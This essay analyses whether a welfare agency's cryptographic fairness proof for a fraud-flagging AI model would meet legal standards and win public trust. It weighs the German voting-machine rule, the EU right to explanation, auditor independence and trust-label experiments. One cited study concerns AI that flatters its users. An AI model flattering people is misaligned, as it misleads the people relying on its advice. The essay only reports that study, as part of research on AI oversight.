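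Passing this test may not reassure many people. Higgins and Levy cite an English survey in which 66% of respondents thought most judges were out of touch with ordinary people. Those respondents might not be reassured if a judge told them that a reasonable person would accept the cryptography.

The rule that Germany's Bundesverfassungsgericht applied to voting machines leads to the opposite verdict, because it requires a check that citizens can make without expert knowledge. A claimant could open a web page and see the word "valid", but she would need an expert to tell her whether the page worked and what it had checked. Similarly, the Nedap voting machines could print two checksums, short codes calculated from their software, for comparison with other records. But that same software calculated the codes, so a tampered program might have printed the expected ones.

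The proof may well be less likely to contain an error than a hand count of paper ballots, which the German rule allows. But the rule also concerns who can discover an error. It applies only to elections, and the court allowed exceptions justified by other constitutional interests. An agency could argue that protecting public money from fraud is such an interest, and its case for secrecy would be stronger than Nedap's, since publishing the model could defeat the model's purpose. That argument might excuse the agency from the rule, but the proof would still not meet it.

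### Why me?

If the agency has 100,000 honest claimants, split equally between the two groups, its model will wrongly flag about 4,100 of them. The proof shows that these mistakes fall roughly evenly on the two groups, but it doesn't explain to a claimant why the model flagged her.

Under the EU court's ruling in C-203/22, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Neither a proof about group averages nor a right to appeal provides this explanation, and without it the person would have to appeal against a reason they do not know.

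The agency might reply that the right doesn't apply, since selecting a claim for investigation decides nothing and an official takes over from there. The argument is fair if her payments continue. It is much weaker if officials routinely suspend payments when the model flags a claim, because losing rent money is a serious effect and the officials would be relying heavily on the model. Article 86 of the AI Act could also cover her case, although national law may restrict these rights to protect fraud investigations. Where the right applies, the arrangement as described doesn't satisfy it.

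Cryptography could make an explanation more reliable. The agency might tell her that the model flagged her because her declared rent changed three times in a year, and prove that the sealed model would not have flagged her for a single change. That would make it hard for the agency to invent a convenient reason. But the same explanation would also help fraudsters, so a court or data protection authority might have to decide how much detail she gets.

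### What the auditor still controls

The proof removes the need to trust the auditor's arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the claims and decide which claimants were honest. Suppose investigators are too quick to see fraud in group B and wrongly record some honest people as fraudsters, including many whom the model had flagged. Those people drop out of the count of false alarms, so the gap looks smaller than it is, even though the proof is still valid.

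An auditor described as "independent" may still not look independent. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) uses a strict definition, under which a third-party auditor has "no obligation or contractual relationship" to the body it audits. Any firm the agency hired would fail that definition, as would every accountant who audits a company's books under contract. The American rule for financial auditors is less strict, and the agency's auditor could pass an equivalent test if its fee and its other work for the agency created no conflict. The hypothetical doesn't include these details, so the question remains open. The auditor's independence would be much easier to defend if parliament's own audit office appointed and paid it.

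### Do labels and proofs raise trust?

For public opinion, the nearest evidence comes from experiments on labels and seals for AI, and their results conflict.

One of the more encouraging studies, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100, then asked again after telling them the systems had earned a certification label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones such as recommending music. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing a label, so some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed the study's purpose.

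*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by showing the label to some people and not others. It reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, and the label raised trust in all of them. In the largest, whose sample was broadly representative of the UK, belief in the system's competence averaged 5.06 out of 7 with the label and 4.27 without it. However, the researchers told the second group that the system had *not* received a label, so suspicion of a system that lacked one may explain some of the difference. People who had seen a labelled system also rated the next, unlabelled one as less competent than other participants did. An honest agency that can't afford certification might therefore lose trust.

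The experiment closest to the hypothetical found no such benefit. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. The adviser was a human or one of three versions of an AI. One version had no assurance, one had a certificate from TÜV (a German body best known for testing cars), and one had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

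| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Dependability (1–7) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 4.43 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 4.45 | €54,454 |
| AI, proved | 3.04 | 4.41 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 4.72 | €59,696 |

None of these differences between the three AI versions was statistically significant. The trust figures are precise enough that the proof probably didn't raise trust by more than about 0.1 points. People did feel that they understood the adviser with the proof better, although the study explained little about the proof. The reported investment results mattered far more. People rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 after hearing that it had made money and 3.42 after hearing that it had lost money, even though they were told that the market was partly to blame for the loss.

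The assurances may have had less effect because they came with caveats. The description of the certified AI included a warning that certification did not ensure that it functioned correctly, and the description of the proved AI had a similar caveat about its standards and processes. An agency that described its own proof honestly would have to include caveats too.

The results may conflict partly because people judge a seal by who issued it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. Participants understood seals for verification the least but wanted them the most. Another possible reason is that labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy, an idea that *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes as a "tipping point".

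People are not good at telling strong certificates from weak ones. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 UK adults how much they would approve of a given body certifying AI for uses that included allocating social housing and pensions. On a seven-point scale, government averaged 4.79, a non-governmental organisation 4.47, a commercial auditor 4.19, and a company's own declaration 4.17. A commercial audit scored almost the same as no outside check. For housing and pensions alone, approval did not differ significantly between any of the four.

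The content of a label can also mislead. When de Almeida and colleagues added the names of seven requirements for trustworthy AI to their label, trust rose further, although the names did not show that the system met them. In interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, 11 of 12 people understood the label's "security" criterion as its designers meant it, but only 2 understood "fair user interaction". In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not change how they judged particular situations, but it made the AI seem more benevolent.

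Publishing how good a system is may be more useful than a seal of approval. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which even partial disclosure of quality could improve people's choices in a simulated market of good and bad AI systems. Claimants have no such market, though, and unfavourable information doesn't always change behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that, among 2,610 people, warnings that an AI flattered its users slightly lowered trust in it but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

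On this evidence, the agency's proof would probably add little to public trust by itself. A familiar and trusted auditor might add more, and so might the appeal to a human, since people tend to object less to AI when a person also considers the case. But a high rating would not show that the public had recognised a good proof, because people might have rated a company's own declaration almost as highly.

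| Standard | Likely verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded observer | Probably met on ethnic bias, doubtful on the agency's own interest | She can take account of the proof, but also knows that the agency saves money |
| German citizen-check rule | Not met | Only experts can judge the proof |
| EU right to explanation | Not met where the right applies | The proof concerns groups, and the appeal comes without reasons |
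| Public opinion | Uncertain | Labels sometimes raise trust, but a mathematical proof did not in the closest experiment |
| Auditor's apparent independence | Depends on who appoints and pays the auditor | The auditor still controls the test data |

### Letting outsiders take part

The agency could improve several of these verdicts without publishing its model. The simplest change would be to let anyone run the software that checks the proof. The scheme by Franzese and colleagues would not allow this, because it relies on a live exchange between the company and one auditor, and a recording of that exchange would not convince anyone else. A proof that the public can check may take more computing to produce. Several groups should also write checking programs independently, so that nobody has to rely on the agency's version as officials relied on Nedap's checksums. These changes would strengthen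 the agency's case before a fair-minded observer and reduce reliance on the auditor. They would not meet the German rule, because most people would still have to trust whoever wrote the program.

Letting outsiders choose test cases would be easier for most people to follow, because they wouldn't need to understand cryptography. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that limited outside access makes it easier for AI companies to misrepresent their systems. After the agency has sealed its model, claimants' groups could submit pairs of invented files that differ only in the surname. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs produced no differences in outcome, the true rate of such differences among pairs like these would very likely be below 0.1%.

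Some evidence suggests that lay people can do this sort of work. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 users spent three weeks auditing AI image generators, other users checked their reports, and ten industry practitioners reviewed them. Bias is easier to spot in a picture than in a list of flagged claims, so the groups would need help designing their files. Fraudsters could also submit files to find out what triggers the model. To prevent this, the agency could limit the number of files and release only totals, but each result would then be less informative. Invented claimants may also not resemble real ones, so the auditor would still need a sample of real claims. It could choose the sample with dice at a public meeting, as Colorado's election officials do to select ballots for audit. These changes would help with the observer and the auditor's apparent independence, and bring the process closer to the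 German ideal.

Receipts would let claimants check part of the record themselves. When the model processed a claim, the claimant would get a code that sealed her file and the model's result, and the agency would publish a list of all the codes. She could confirm at once that hers was on the list and, after any investigation was over, open the seal and compare the contents with her file. If the agency had altered or left out 1,000 records among 100,000, and 300 randomly chosen people checked theirs, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would find a problem.

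A dishonest agency would tamper with the records of people unlikely to check, such as those who are seriously ill or don't read the language well. Advice charities could check on behalf of a random selection of claimants, with their permission. The agency would also have to pay for a system to handle lost codes and disputed results. Of these changes, receipts come closest to meeting the German rule, since a person can compare two records without special knowledge. But she would still need software to open the seal, and she could not confirm the total for everyone.

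A citizen panel would give the public some control over what the auditor looks for. Higgins and Levy note that courts could have referred questions of bias to a jury, the traditional representative of the public, rather than to an imaginary observer. An agency could similarly choose 24 people by lot to decide which groups the auditor compares, how large a gap between them is acceptable, and whether to count missed fraud as well as false alarms. The auditor would then have to answer the panel's questions in public.

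Involving a panel of citizens would make the auditor look less like the agency's contractor. It might also increase public trust, although the panel's approval could reassure people without good reason. The work would take weeks of people's time, and whoever briefed the panel could steer it. The members might also share popular prejudices, so they should be able to add to the comparisons that equality law requires but not remove any. Other citizens would still have to trust the panel, so this arrangement would not meet the German rule.

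The agency would have to give reasons to satisfy the EU right to explanation. It could state the main facts behind a flag when someone appeals, and hold back only details that a court or regulator agreed would help fraudsters. The official hearing the appeal should see the full grounds and be free to reject them. Specific reasons also made automated decisions seem much fairer in the German experiments on decision letters.

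Giving reasons takes staff time. If half of the 4,100 wrongly flagged claimants appealed and each case took four hours, the agency would need about five more full-time officials, not counting those needed for appeals from people who had broken the rules. The agency could reduce this work by flagging fewer people, but it would then probably miss more fraud.
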